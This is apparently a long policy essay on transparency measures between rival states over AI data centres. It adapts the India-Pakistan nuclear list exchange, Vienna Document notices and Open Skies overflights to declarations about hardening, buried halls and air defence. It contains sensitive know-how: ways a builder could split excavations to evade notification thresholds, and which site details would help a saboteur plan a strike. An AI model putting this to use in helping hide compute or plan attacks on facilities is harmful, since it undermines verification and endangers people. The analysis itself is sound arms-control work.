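The form below and the site it describes are invented for illustration. The company that owns the site gives the details to its government, which sends the form to rival states each December.

| Field | Entry for 2027 | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Latitude and longitude of the perimeter | Exact |
| Power capacity | 500–750 megawatts | Range |
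| Buried floor area | 5,000–10,000 square metres | Range |
| Air defence | Against drones: yes. Against aircraft: no. Against missiles: no | Yes/no |
| Network isolation | Training network cut off from the internet: yes | Yes/no |
| Planned changes | One more buried hall, under 5,000 square metres, by the end of 2028, in addition to existing ones | Range, with a year |

The location has to be exact. If it were vague, the owner could later point to a different building, and a rival could not match the form to its own photographs. An exact location helps an attacker little, since large data centres are costly to conceal anyway. The coordinates should mark the site's perimeter but not the individual halls or the substation.

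Power capacity sets an upper limit on the number of chips. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including its cooling (a round number for illustration), the site could run between about 330,000 and 500,000 chips. A rival can therefore tell that the site is large enough to matter. An exact figure, updated every year, would also show when new chips had arrived, whereas a range hides growth until the site crosses a boundary. The drawback is that the owner could expand from 510 to 740 megawatts, an increase of 45%, without changing the entry. Total capacity is of little use to an attacker, and the owner doesn't have to declare the route by which power enters the site, which would be useful.

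The buried floor area shows a rival how much of the computing might survive an attack. Suppose the computers use 10 kilowatts per square metre, another number chosen for the example. The buried halls could then hold at most 100 megawatts of computers, which is no more than a fifth of the capacity of a site of 500 megawatts or more. The rival can conclude, without seeing a drawing, that most of the training cluster is still within reach. A state planning a breakout would like filling in this entry least, because it would have to leave its computers exposed or lie. The form omits the depth of the halls, the thickness of the roof and the location of the entrances, which an attacker would want to know. The floor area can't show whether a copy of the model weights is underground, since the drives that store them take up very little space.

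The form lists defences against drones, aircraft and missiles separately because each suggests that the owner fears a different kind of attack. After the strikes of March 2026, jammers and guns against drones are easy to explain. Long-range missiles that could shoot down another great power's bombers are harder to explain, though the owner might just be afraid of that power. A yes or no answer would give an attacker little beyond what a photograph of a launcher shows, but the number of launchers and the gaps in their radar coverage would help an attacker plan a raid. Since crews can move launchers within hours, the entry should cover anything the owner expects to station at the site during the year.

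Network isolation is the least useful field in the declaration. Builders of both kinds isolate their training networks, so a "yes" would barely change a rival's estimate, and inspectors couldn't confirm it without tracing cables. An honest "no" would encourage hackers to target the site, so most states would probably answer "yes" even if it were false. Negotiators could drop the question without losing much.

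Planned changes may be the most valuable field on the form and also the most dangerous. A rival that sees one excavation may expect many more and decide to act before they are finished, so the owner declares how much it intends to build. But a would-be saboteur could use a completion date to work out how long they have to act, so the entry gives a year instead of a month. As in the Vienna Document, the entry states whether the work adds to existing halls or replaces them. The next year's form would report whether the owner had kept to the plan.

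### The lists that India and Pakistan exchange

India and Pakistan provide the closest precedent for declaring sensitive sites to a rival. After Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plants. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) describes a 1983 meeting in Vienna at which Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would answer such a strike by attacking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In December 1985, Rajiv Gandhi and Zia-ul-Haq publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Their foreign secretaries signed a formal agreement on 31 December 1988, during a summit in Islamabad between Gandhi and Pakistan's new prime minister, Benazir Bhutto. The situation resembles the one in the argument for preventive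 sabotage, because each country had a nuclear programme with civil and military uses and feared an attack meant to stop it.

The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), available from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has three articles. The first forbids each country to take part, directly or indirectly, in any action that aims to destroy or damage the other's nuclear installations, defined broadly to include everything from power reactors and enrichment plants to stores of radioactive material. The second requires each country to tell the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January and whenever there is a change. The third deals with ratification. The agreement does not provide for inspections. Mehmood found that Pakistan had wanted a clause on regular contacts, which India suspected would become a way to introduce inspections.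 Pakistan denied this but eventually gave up the clause.

The agreement requires each country to give only a site's coordinates. The country need not say whether the site holds a reactor or a weapons plant, how big it is or how it is defended. NTI's overview, *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, confirms that the agreement doesn't require detailed disclosure of nuclear activities. Neither government publishes its list. The coordinates may also be imprecise, because on one interpretation Mehmood reports, an "installation" can be a wide area containing several facilities. The agreement is a precedent for only the first of the six fields in the imaginary form.

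The two countries first exchanged lists on 1 January 1992 and have done so every year since, including during the military standoff of early 2002. The Tribune's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* reports the 35th exchange, on 1 January 2026, when relations were still frozen after four days of fighting the previous May. Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, attribute the agreement's survival partly to its narrow scope and therefore consider proposals to widen it risky.

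Some critics call the exchange symbolic, arguing that nuclear deterrence keeps the sites safe and that satellites have made the lists obsolete. Mehmood counters that the armed forces can mark the coordinates as off limits, and that a commander who wants to attack a site needs permission from the political leadership, which slows a crisis. However, he only presumes that the forces load the coordinates into their weapon systems. He also argues that the agreement has let both countries protect their nuclear sites with minimal defences and at lower cost. If he is right, a similar pledge for AI sites might reduce the hardening that alarms rivals.

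The exchange has clearly continued through bad times, but it is much harder to show that it prevented any attacks. India and Pakistan had other good reasons not to attack each other's reactors, including the risk of nuclear retaliation and of radioactive fallout near their own borders. The fallout risk would not deter an attack on a data centre, because bombing one would release no radiation.

The promise not to attack also separates these lists from target lists, but AI rivals may be unwilling to make it. A state that depends on sabotage to stop a breakout would give up its main defence. According to NTI's overview, Pakistan has repeatedly rejected Indian proposals to extend the agreement to civilian and economic targets, and Mehmood thinks that widening it would upset the balance between reassurance and deterrence. A country behind in AI might refuse a pledge on data centres for much the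 same reason. The pledge would also have to cover hacking. The 1988 text doesn't mention cyberattacks, so Mehmood recommends a separate agreement to ban them against nuclear sites.

### Sites missing from the list

A state could leave the sites that matter most off any such list. Akhtar and Neog concede that outsiders cannot tell whether India and Pakistan list everything they should, and the agreement has no procedure for checking.

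A non-attack pledge gives owners one reason to declare their sites honestly, since a rival can't deliberately spare a site it doesn't know about. That may be enough to persuade the owner of a site that trains commercial models, but the owner of a breakout site would probably prefer secrecy.

Secrecy is difficult to keep at this scale, though, and once a list exists, a site's absence from it becomes evidence. Take a rival that thinks there is a 30% chance that a large site it has found belongs to a breakout project. Suppose half of breakout builders would leave such a site off the list, and 5% of defensive builders would do so through error or a dispute over the rules. (These numbers are invented.) If the site is missing, the estimate rises to

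0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.15 / 0.185 = 81%

If the site is on the list, the estimate falls to about 18%, still slightly above the 17% at which early sabotage became worthwhile in the heavy-hardening calculation.

A careful breakout builder would therefore declare the site and lie about its contents. If such builders list their sites as often as everyone else, the list alone leaves the rival's estimate at 30%. For large sites, then, false entries are a more serious problem than missing ones, and a rival can catch them only by checking the individual fields.

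Small sites are easier to leave out of the data exchange. If the form applied only above 100 megawatts, an owner could spread 720 megawatts of computing over eight sites of 90 megawatts each without having to declare any of them. Training a single model across several sites is harder than training it in one, but an owner with something to hide might accept the difficulty. To reduce this gap, states could declare the combined capacity of their smaller sites as a range. Inspectors could also search places not on the list, as they can under the Vienna Document.

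A state could also declare its large data centres that do not train or run advanced AI models, following the Vienna Document's line for look-alikes. A rival that spotted one from above would then know what its owner claimed it was. This would remove some false alarms, but it would not help for long if the owner put the building to a new use.

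## Advance notice and requests for explanation

A yearly declaration soon goes out of date. If an owner decides in January to bury a data hall and the next declaration isn't due until December, a rival may spend most of the year watching an excavation that the owner hasn't declared. The Vienna Document addresses the same problem with armies by requiring states to give notice of large military activities before they start, and by letting any state ask about activity that worries it.

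### Notice of military exercises

Under the Vienna Document, a state must notify all other participating states in writing at least 42 days before a large military activity begins. If the activity reaches a somewhat higher threshold, the state must also invite them to send observers. The 2011 version kept the thresholds from the 1999 version, and reaching any one of them triggers the corresponding requirement.

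| Forces taking part | Notice | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery of at least 100 mm | 250 | 250 |
| Troops landing by sea, helicopter or parachute | 3,000 | 3,500 |

An exercise with 8,000 troops and 260 tanks therefore requires notice because of its tanks, but the state need not invite observers. The first four rows apply to land forces that train under a single command and form a division or at least two brigades or regiments. They also apply to forces that enter the zone from outside or gather at one point within it. If the air force plans 200 or more flights by aircraft other than helicopters, the notice must mention them.

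*Confidence- and security-building measures in Europe*, Anthony's review of the year 2014, describes reducing the risk that others mistake training for an attack as one of the main contributions of the European measures. Advance notice of a military activity gives its purpose, the numbers of troops and weapons, the area, and the dates of each phase. It must also explain how the activity relates to any other notifiable one.

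By 15 November each year, states also send one another a calendar of the notifiable activities they expect to hold the following year. In the later notice, they must point out any changes from the calendar. Other governments therefore hear about a September exercise roughly ten months ahead and get the details six weeks ahead.

The document also limits how often a state may hold large exercises. According to Anthony, a state may hold an activity with more than 40,000 troops, 900 tanks, 2,000 armoured combat vehicles or 900 heavy artillery pieces only once in three calendar years. Smaller notifiable activities have yearly limits of three or six, depending on their size.

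The state where the activity takes place must give notice, even if its own forces take no part. For AI sites, this would make the United Arab Emirates responsible for announcing new protection at an American company's data centre there. The United States would also have to give notice if it supplied enough of the protection, for instance by stationing its own air-defence battery at the site.

### Exercises called without warning

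A commander testing how fast troops can react cannot warn them six weeks ahead, so the Vienna Document makes an exception for notifiable activities "carried out without advance notice to the troops involved". The state may wait until those troops start moving before it notifies other states. The exception does not require it to prove that the troops were surprised.

Russia began holding large exercises of this kind often in 2013, when it held six, and Anthony lists five more in 2014. Russian authorities said they needed to test military reforms meant to produce smaller, faster-reacting forces. But the February 2014 exercise appears to have positioned forces that later took part in the Crimea operation, and to have concealed the movement of special forces and airborne troops on their way there.

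A government can be more open than the exception requires. *Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document of Armed Forces combat readiness exercise* (2025), a report by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA, describes a voluntary notice of a snap exercise that had begun on 3 February. Belarus told the other states the exercise's objectives, timing and number of participants. This information would help a neighbour judge the exercise, but it came too late for the neighbour to prepare.

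AI sites would need a similar exception. An owner warned that drones may attack the next day cannot wait 42 days to install guns. A rule proposed here would let the owner's government give notice when the equipment arrives, for anything that crews can set up within days and later remove. Excavation would never qualify, because an underground data hall cannot be dug and equipped within days. Owners would be most likely to abuse the exception by repeatedly renewing a permanent defence as a temporary one, so any emergency measure still in place after 42 days would need a full explanation.

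### Asking about unusual activity

The Vienna Document's chapter on risk reduction lets states ask about unannounced activities. The activity must be unusual, unscheduled, militarily significant and outside the forces' normal peacetime locations. The worried state sends a request giving the cause of its concern and, as far as it can, the type and location of the activity. The other state has 48 hours to answer the questions and provide any other information that would explain the activity. All participating states receive the request and the reply.

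A state that finds the answer unconvincing may ask for a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours. Other worried states may join. The OSCE's Chairman-in-Office (the foreign minister of the country leading the organisation that year) or a representative chairs the meeting and reports to all members. Either side can then call a meeting of all participating states, again within 48 hours. The OSCE's Permanent Council and Forum for Security Co-operation assess the situation together at that meeting and may recommend ways to stabilise it and halt the activity. If each step follows without delay, a dispute can go from the first question to a full meeting in six days.

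The chapter sets no penalty for failing to answer a request. The state that asked can still take the matter to all the members, but the OSCE normally decides by consensus, so a state under suspicion can block a recommendation. Russia left a request from Ukraine unanswered in February 2022, shortly before it invaded. Every other member could at least see that Russia had not answered, which they could not have done if Ukraine had asked privately.

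The wording would need to change for AI sites, because digging at a commercial data centre involves no military forces and the building stays in its normal location. An adapted version could cover any change in protection that the yearly form and later notices had not mentioned. The 48-hour limit suits a missile battery that has appeared overnight. For construction, a government may need two weeks to get a reliable answer from the company, and the delay would matter little because a buried hall takes many months to build.

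Suppose a rival's satellite photographs a 90-metre trench at a site whose form listed no planned work. The rival asks for an explanation, and the owner's government replies that the trench is for cooling pipes and will be two metres deep. The government could be lying, but the rival can now check its claim against later images. If builders deepen the trench and cover it with thick concrete, the rival has much better evidence than the first photograph gave it.

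A rival might also use requests to gather intelligence. The chapter doesn't limit their number, and answers that each seem harmless may together reveal a lot, as Daley warns of repeated questions. In the OSCE, more than fifty governments see when a state asks frivolous questions. Two rivals with a private channel would have no such audience, but they could require each request to include evidence for the concern. The asking state would rightly hesitate to share its best satellite images, which would reveal how capable its satellites are, but commercial images would often be enough.

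### Incidents, visits and demonstrations

The same chapter covers hazardous military incidents. Each state names a point of contact, and the state whose forces are involved in an incident should quickly tell the others what it knows. An affected state may ask for clarification and should receive a prompt reply.

Anthony notes that states had not used the Vienna Document to discuss hazardous incidents, even though a civilian airliner crashed in the Ukrainian conflict zone in July 2014 and Russian military aircraft twice came worryingly close to airliners that year. In both encounters, the Russian crews had switched off their transponders, which show air traffic controllers where an aircraft is. Anthony acknowledges that the document's measures were a response to militarily significant activities, so it is debatable whether they apply to civil aviation, but he thinks they should.

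Incidents at AI sites would also involve both civil and military concerns. Jammers meant for drones might disrupt an airliner's navigation, or a transformer might explode during an important training run. After an explosion, the owner will wonder about sabotage, and the rival's denial will prove little because a saboteur would deny it too. It could be more useful for the owner to tell the rival that it suspects an ordinary equipment failure, since the rival would then have less reason to expect retaliation and prepare for it. Washington and Beijing could send such messages through the AI-incident channel announced in September 2026.

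When a written answer leaves doubts, a visit may help. The Vienna Document encourages states to invite worried neighbours to the area concerned. The host decides how many visitors may come, pays their costs inside the country, and should take account of what they want to see. The visitors may circulate comments afterwards. A state with combat aircraft must also open one of its air bases to visitors at least once every five years, for at least 24 hours, and show them every type of aircraft there.

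A host can plan a route that avoids anything suspicious, so an invitation alone proves little. A visit can be more useful while the hall is only half dug, because visitors can measure its floor before the roof hides it and the host has no computers there yet to keep secret. A scheme for AI sites could follow the Vienna Document in setting a higher threshold for inviting observers than for giving notice, and require an invitation at this stage for any excavation above, say, 15,000 square metres. The host would want the visit to happen before builders install the reinforcement, because its layout would help someone planning to bomb the hall.

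Another provision requires the first state that deploys a new type of major weapon in the zone to demonstrate it to the others within a year. A similar demonstration of a new anti-drone gun would help foreign analysts recognise it in photographs of a data centre. The demonstration would be weaker evidence of the gun's limits, since the crew could hide its full range.

### Which changes at an AI site deserve notice

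No published scheme sets notification thresholds for AI sites, so the following rules are illustrative. A change warrants notification if it makes sabotage much harder and a rival is likely to see it and wonder why. The notification must also be safe to give, which affects its timing.

| Change | What triggers notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Halls buried | 5,000 square metres of floor | 42 days before digging |
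| Air defence deployed | Any weapon able to hit aircraft or missiles | On arrival |
| Outside networks cut | A whole site offline for more than a week | As soon as it passes a week |
| Computing dispersed | A fifth of a site's capacity moved within a year | After the chips arrive |

The case for advance notice is clearest for buried halls, because they make a military strike much harder, they take a long time to build, and the work is visible from satellites. The notice would give the planned floor area, the purpose and the month digging starts. Unlike a notice of a military exercise, it would omit the dates of later phases, because these would show a saboteur when the site was most exposed.

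The air-defence rule leaves out guns and jammers that only work against drones, because they alarm a rival less than long-range missiles do and the yearly form already covers them.

Isolating a training cluster is normal practice and needs no notice. It's more surprising when a busy commercial site disappears from the network altogether. Customers will notice, foreign hackers will lose access, and a rival may suspect that the state has taken over the site for a secret project. The cause may be a broken cable or a criminal attack, so the rule allows a week for repairs. The notice need not describe the fault.

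Dispersal makes a project harder to stop because an attacker has to hit more places. Notice should come after the move, since chips on a lorry are easier to steal than chips in a guarded building. It would state how much computing power was moved and which sites received it. Copying model weights to a backup site would not require notice, because a rival couldn't check how many copies existed and keeping a backup is a normal precaution.

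Most security work needs no notice. Encryption, staff vetting, cameras, better locks and software fixes do little to stop a bomb, and a rival rarely sees them. If 40 sites each made 50 such changes a year, their government would have to send 2,000 notices, and one about an underground hall would be easy to miss. Some notices would also reveal weaknesses to attackers. Announcing that a site is replacing faulty locks could prompt a break-in before the new ones arrive, and announcing a spare transformer at one site suggests that others have none.

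### Splitting a project to stay below the threshold

Any threshold gives a builder a reason to stay just below it. If the threshold is 5,000 square metres, a builder who wants 12,000 can dig three halls of 4,000 without giving notice. At the 10 kilowatts of computing per square metre assumed for the imaginary site, the three halls could hold 120 megawatts of computers, almost a quarter of the capacity of a 500-megawatt site.

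The Vienna Document has the same weakness. It counts exercises under different commands separately, so a state can avoid giving notice by splitting a large exercise into parts that each fall below the threshold. Western governments suspected Russia and Belarus of doing this in their Zapad exercise of 2017. The notice form includes a question about how an activity relates to other notifiable ones, but this doesn't help when every part is too small to be notifiable.

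The yearly form would eventually reveal the three halls, since the entry for buried floor area would rise by at least two ranges, but by then the builder might have finished much of the digging.

A running total deals with the problem sooner. The owner adds up all the buried floor area begun at a site since its first declaration, and its government gives notice before the work that takes the total to 5,000 square metres, then 10,000, and so on. The first hall brings the total to 4,000 and needs no notice. The second would bring it to 8,000, so the government must give notice 42 days before digging begins. The third would bring it to 12,000, passing the 10,000 threshold, and needs another notice.

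The total must never reset to zero. If the rule counted only the previous three years, a builder could start a hall of just under 5,000 square metres every three years and bury almost 20,000 square metres in four halls without giving notice.

The builder can still spread the halls across different sites. A country with 40 sites could bury 4,900 square metres at each, or 196,000 in all, without sending a notice. These halls could hold 1,960 megawatts of computers, about as much as four large sites. The yearly forms wouldn't reveal the scale of the programme either, because every site would truthfully report less than 5,000 square metres.

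A second running total, for the whole country, would narrow this gap. If the government also had to give notice each time that total grew by another 20,000 square metres, the same programme would trigger nine notices. A builder might then put a hall on the next plot under another company's name and call it a warehouse. Treating buildings that share a power supply as one site would catch some of these cases, but a hall with its own generators would go undeclared until someone noticed what was inside.

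Computers may also become denser. If later models used 30 kilowatts per square metre, a single hall of 4,900 square metres could draw 147 megawatts, more than the original three halls together. A threshold in square metres would therefore need regular revision, as the Vienna Document's limits have. Anthony explains that the document first set them for the huge exercises of the Cold War and that later editions lowered them as exercises shrank. He saw a strong case for revisiting them after 2014. A threshold in megawatts would not need regular revision, but a rival can measure an excavation from above much more easily than it can count the computers inside a hall.

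### Whether notice invites an attack

The obvious danger of advance notice is that a rival considering preventive sabotage would learn when the training cluster will move underground and would want to strike before then.

For slow construction, notice adds less to this danger than it seems to. Suppose a hall takes 18 months to build and a rival's satellites would discover it two months after digging began. Without notice, the rival has 16 months to attack the exposed cluster. With 42 days' notice before digging, it has a little over 19. The extra time may help it prepare, but 16 months was already enough.

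Surprise may do more harm, because a rival that discovers an unannounced excavation has to guess how much more will follow. With the numbers used earlier, a rival that puts the chance of a breakout at 30% would attack early if it expected heavy hardening, but would wait if it believed a notice that only one modest hall was planned.

This argument works only if the rival believes the notice and the plan really is modest. The rival can check the size of the excavation as the work proceeds, so it may detect a false notice while there is still time to respond. A truthful notice of heavy hardening is more troubling because it confirms the rival's fears and gives it a start date. An honest owner with such a plan could start by hardening the computers that run public services and say so in the notice.

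Limiting how many halls a state could start each year, as the Vienna Document limits large exercises, would not remove the danger. Each step would alarm the rival less, but the protection would take longer to finish, and the pressure to attack is greatest while it is unfinished.

The objection is much stronger for measures that take effect quickly. Crews can set up a missile battery in hours. If a state had to announce the battery 42 days ahead, its rival would have six weeks to strike the undefended site instead of almost no time. Advance warning of a network cut would likewise give hackers time to plant malicious software before they lost access. In both cases, the state could give notice afterward. This would sacrifice some predictability, but the rival could still ask for an explanation and receive one within 48 hours.

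## Overflights and satellite images

A rival that hears about a new trench at an AI site will want to see it. An aircraft can photograph the site if the owner's government agrees, and a satellite can do so without that consent. The Treaty on Open Skies set out detailed procedures for such flights, and most of these procedures would suit a data centre as well as a tank depot.

### One flight from start to finish

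Every flight counts against a quota. A state's passive quota is the number of flights it must accept each year, and its active quota, which can't exceed its passive quota, is the number it may make over other states. The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) gave the United States a passive quota of 42. Russia and Belarus shared another 42, Germany and France had 12 each, and Portugal had 2. No state may use more than half of another's passive quota, so any one state could fly over the United States at most 21 times a year.

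The observing state must notify the host and all other parties at least 72 hours before its team arrives. The host must acknowledge the notice within 24 hours. The host may insist on providing the aircraft, which removes any fear of hidden sensors.

If the visitors bring their own aircraft, its sensors arrive under covers that the crew can remove only from outside. Up to ten host inspectors then have eight hours to search the aircraft, and they may use X-ray and ultrasound equipment. They check that the sensors match those the parties certified earlier and that nothing else is on board. They can also ask for a demonstration flight of up to two hours. The treaty bans equipment for intercepting electronic signals, which would reassure the owner of an AI site.

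The visitors hand over their proposed route after they arrive, at least 24 hours before take-off. The host has four hours to accept it or suggest changes. It may suggest changes because of bad weather, a closed airfield or a breach of the treaty's rules, but it can't put any place off limits. If the route crosses a firing range, the host must suspend the firing or offer another height, route or time. The aircraft may not circle over one spot or cross its own path unless both sides agree.

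The host knows about four days ahead that a flight is coming, but may learn the route only a day ahead. Spitzer (2019), in *Cooperative transparency*, points out that a day is long enough to cover sensitive equipment. Filling in an excavation would take longer.

At least two monitors from the host country fly with the visitors and watch the aircraft's height and sensors. The crew may not transmit pictures during the flight. After landing, officials from both sides seal the recordings and later watch them being processed. Both countries get copies, and any other party can request them. The observing state sends a report to every party within seven days of leaving.

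The procedure is well tested. The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021) reports more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019, before the United States and Russia left the treaty.

A flight from Washington's Dulles airport could cover 4,900 kilometres, and Spitzer estimates that one mission can photograph 30 to 50 military sites. If a country had 40 AI sites, a few flights could photograph most of them, depending on how far apart they were, whereas the Vienna Document's formula would allow only one visit a year.

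### Resolution limits

The treaty allows four kinds of sensor and limits how much detail each may record. Film cameras and video cameras have the same limit.

| Sensor | Limit | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Film and video cameras | 30 cm | Buildings, vehicles and their general type |
| Thermal infrared | 50 cm | Heat from vehicles and factories, by day or night |
| Sideways-looking radar | 3 m | Large structures, through cloud or darkness |

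Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues explain in *Open Skies* (2004) that the resolution limits let analysts identify major weapons reliably but not study them in detail. At 30 cm, analysts can recognise a tank but, according to Spitzer, not its antenna.

For a digital camera, the usual measure of detail is the ground sampling distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers:

ground sampling distance = pixel size × height ÷ focal length

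The pixel size is the width of one light-sensitive element in the camera, and a lens with a longer focal length magnifies more. A camera with 10-micrometre pixels and a 150 mm lens, flying at 4,500 metres, records details of 0.00001 × 4,500 ÷ 0.15 = 0.3 metres, or 30 cm. At half that height, it would record details of 15 cm, so the parties set a minimum height for each camera, and the host's monitors make sure the crew keeps to it.

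A state can choose its camera lenses to suit different flying heights. The cameras Germany bought for its new Open Skies aircraft, for example, have 4.6-micrometre pixels and lenses from 23 to 90 mm. Spitzer lists heights for the aircraft from 1,550 to 5,870 metres. By the formula, each pixel covers about 31 cm of ground with the shortest lens at the lowest height, and 30 cm with the longest lens at the greatest height. An image 11,608 pixels wide then covers a strip about 3.5 kilometres across, which is wide enough for most AI sites.

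The Open Skies Treaty dates from the age of film, which has no pixels, so it measures resolution with a bar test instead of ground sampling distance. The crew photographs a target of black and white bars in several widths, and the resolution is the width of the narrowest bar that analysts can make out. The result depends on blur, haze and film grain as well as on the camera and its height, which alone determine ground sampling distance.

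Spitzer considers the two measures roughly equivalent, but they can differ. If 30 cm pixels line up exactly with 30 cm bars, the picture shows clean stripes. If they are offset by 15 cm, every pixel covers half a black bar and half a white one, and the stripes merge into an even grey.

### What images show of AI sites

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) examines what ordinary satellite images can show about data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. A trained imagery analyst compared images of two sites with company announcements, permits and power utility data. At a resolution of 50 cm, the analyst could look for large, pale, flat roofs over the data halls, substations on grey concrete, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with big round fans.

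At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the analyst followed the construction of a 100-megawatt data centre by the Emirati company Khazna. Khazna announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and the pictures were consistent with this. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from 3 April showed that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised that the centre would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

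A rival could check the planned changes in a site declaration in the same way. The pictures would show whether the owner was building what it had announced, though not why. Khazna's mistake also shows that a false statement may be just publicity. A rival that treated every optimistic press release as deception would raise many false alarms.

The other site is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which has about 200,000 GPUs. The analyst found three substations there. The local utility had put the planned capacity of one at 150 megawatts, and a second was about the same size, so the analyst inferred that it would also supply roughly 150. The utility's figures supported this. The research organisation Epoch AI developed another method, which estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. It gave 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, whose published capacity was 300.

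That range is too wide to check the imaginary form's power entry of 500–750 megawatts. With the same relative error, the estimate for a 600-megawatt site would run from 400 to 1,000 megawatts.

Counting objects outdoors worked better. In 2024 xAI sought a permit to run 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but by spring 2025 photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. It then got approval for 15 permanent ones, and an image from October 2025 showed 12. The declared number, the flight and public pressure together changed what the owner did, although the pressure came from neighbours, not a rival state.

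According to the Federation of American Scientists, cameras can't see chips or anything else inside a finished building, although pictures of the foundations may show how many rows of computers the owner plans to install. Clouds block the view, and a nearby substation may serve another customer. The Federation adds that satellites are better at following construction than at monitoring a completed site, where little changes outside.

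According to the study, data centres can look too generic for analysts to find without a known location. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart add, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), that AI data centres are hard to tell from other data centres in satellite images. A declaration helps with both problems by giving an address and the owner's account of what the building is for. The rival can then test that account, but will need evidence other than photographs of the roof.

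### Which protection a camera can see

Overhead images are good for checking large outdoor protection. A berm, an earth bank that shields a building from blast, is many metres wide. A missile launcher on a 12-metre lorry would be 40 pixels long in an image with 30 cm resolution. However, its crew can drive it into a shed before the aircraft arrives, so it is easier to confirm from a photograph that a site has air defence than that it has none. Small jammers may go unnoticed even in the open.

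An open excavation gives a rival the most information. In an invented example, a pit measures 90 metres by 55, or 4,950 square metres, just below the notification threshold suggested earlier. If analysts overestimate each side by one 30 cm pixel, they get 4,994 square metres, so they can still tell that the pit is below 5,000. But they can't tell from one vertical picture how many floors it will hold. With three floors, the owner could fit almost 15,000 square metres of computers into it.

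Dunay and colleagues note that Open Skies crews routinely take stereo pictures, overlapping images from slightly different positions that let analysts calculate heights. The same method would give the depth of the pit, which would answer the question about floors but also reveal a detail deliberately left off the imaginary form. An owner might prefer to let in a visitor who measures the pit and reports only the number of floors.

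Once builders have put on the roof and replaced the soil, a photograph shows little more than a field. The buried hall still has to get rid of heat. Fifty megawatts of computers produce 50 megawatts of heat, so analysts could look for more cooling equipment than the visible buildings need. At a site the size of Colossus this method would probably fail, because a 50-megawatt hall could easily fit within the uncertainty of an estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts.

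Cameras on aircraft and satellites cannot detect network isolation, encryption, staff vetting or a backup copy of the model weights. A rival would have to either send inspectors to check for these measures or accept the owner's word.

### What flights add to satellites

When Dunay and colleagues wrote in 2004, the best commercial satellites had a resolution of 60 cm, half as fine as the treaty's cameras. By 2016, according to an article from the Stimson Center, an American research organisation, anyone could buy images at 25 cm. A state therefore no longer needs an aircraft if it only wants a sharp photograph of a data centre.

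A flight still provides evidence that both sides accept. If the United States published a satellite picture of a buried hall in China, China could call it a fake, and the United States would not want to release its sharpest images to prove otherwise. Open Skies pictures are much harder to dismiss because officials from both countries check the camera, watch the processing and, with digital cameras, confirm that the operators have erased the raw data. According to Spitzer, commercial satellite companies themselves confirm that no satellite imagery matches this standard of authenticity.

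States without their own satellites gain more from overflights. They can buy commercial images, but Spitzer found that photographing 30 to 50 sites in one flight cost less than buying as many satellite pictures. They can also share flights. In 2015, Ukraine, Romania and seven other countries joined American flights over Russia, and the Stimson Center argues that this reassured allies worried about Russian behaviour. These benefits would be small for the United States and China, which have plenty of satellites, but would matter more to countries that want to judge for themselves when one accuses the other.

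The Open Skies Treaty also gives a state the right to observe another's territory from the air. A host that bars a flight must state its reasons immediately and explain them in writing to all parties within seven days. Satellites don't need the consent of the government below, so their pictures don't show whether that government is willing to be seen. Accepting flights is only weak evidence of good intentions, though, because a state that has already finished its underground halls risks little by accepting them.

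Aircraft also have two technical advantages. Some Open Skies cameras work from as low as about 1,100 metres, beneath clouds that would block a satellite's view. Aircraft can also record heat in much finer detail. The treaty allows thermal images with a resolution as fine as 50 cm, while the commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, has a thermal resolution of up to 3.5 metres. Germany expected its thermal cameras to reach 90 to 130 cm, but in 2019 the parties had not yet agreed how to certify them.

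Satellites can photograph a site without notice, which makes them useful alongside flights. A rival could buy satellite images of an AI site just before it announces a flight, and again after it submits the route. If a large tarpaulin appears only in the later images, the rival knows which part of the site to ask about.

### The rule against hiding things from satellites

National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors used to check on another state. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 relied on them instead of inspectors. It barred each side from interfering with the other's sensors, for example by blinding a satellite with a laser, and from using deliberate concealment to impede verification. These rules did not require either side to change its current construction practices, so putting an ordinary roof on a factory would not have broken the treaty.

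Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, applied the rule against interference to AI in a 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would limit the scale of AI training and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. States would use their national technical means to look for violations, and other states would be forbidden to interfere. The draft is meant to enforce a halt, so using its rule to check declarations about protection would extend the rule to a different purpose.

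Data centres need roofs, so the rule could not require owners to leave everything in view. A buried hall is harder to classify because the soil both stops bombs and hides what is underneath. A workable version, proposed here, would let owners cover a hall only after rivals have had a chance to photograph it.

The INF Treaty similarly allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to ask each other to open the roofs of shelters at bases for long-range mobile missiles. The host had six hours to open the roofs and move the missiles outside, and had to leave them in view until 12 hours after the request. Each side could ask six times a year. The owner of an AI site might leave each pit uncovered for a week once it had reached its full size. The pit would not yet contain any computers, so a saboteur would gain little from the exposure.

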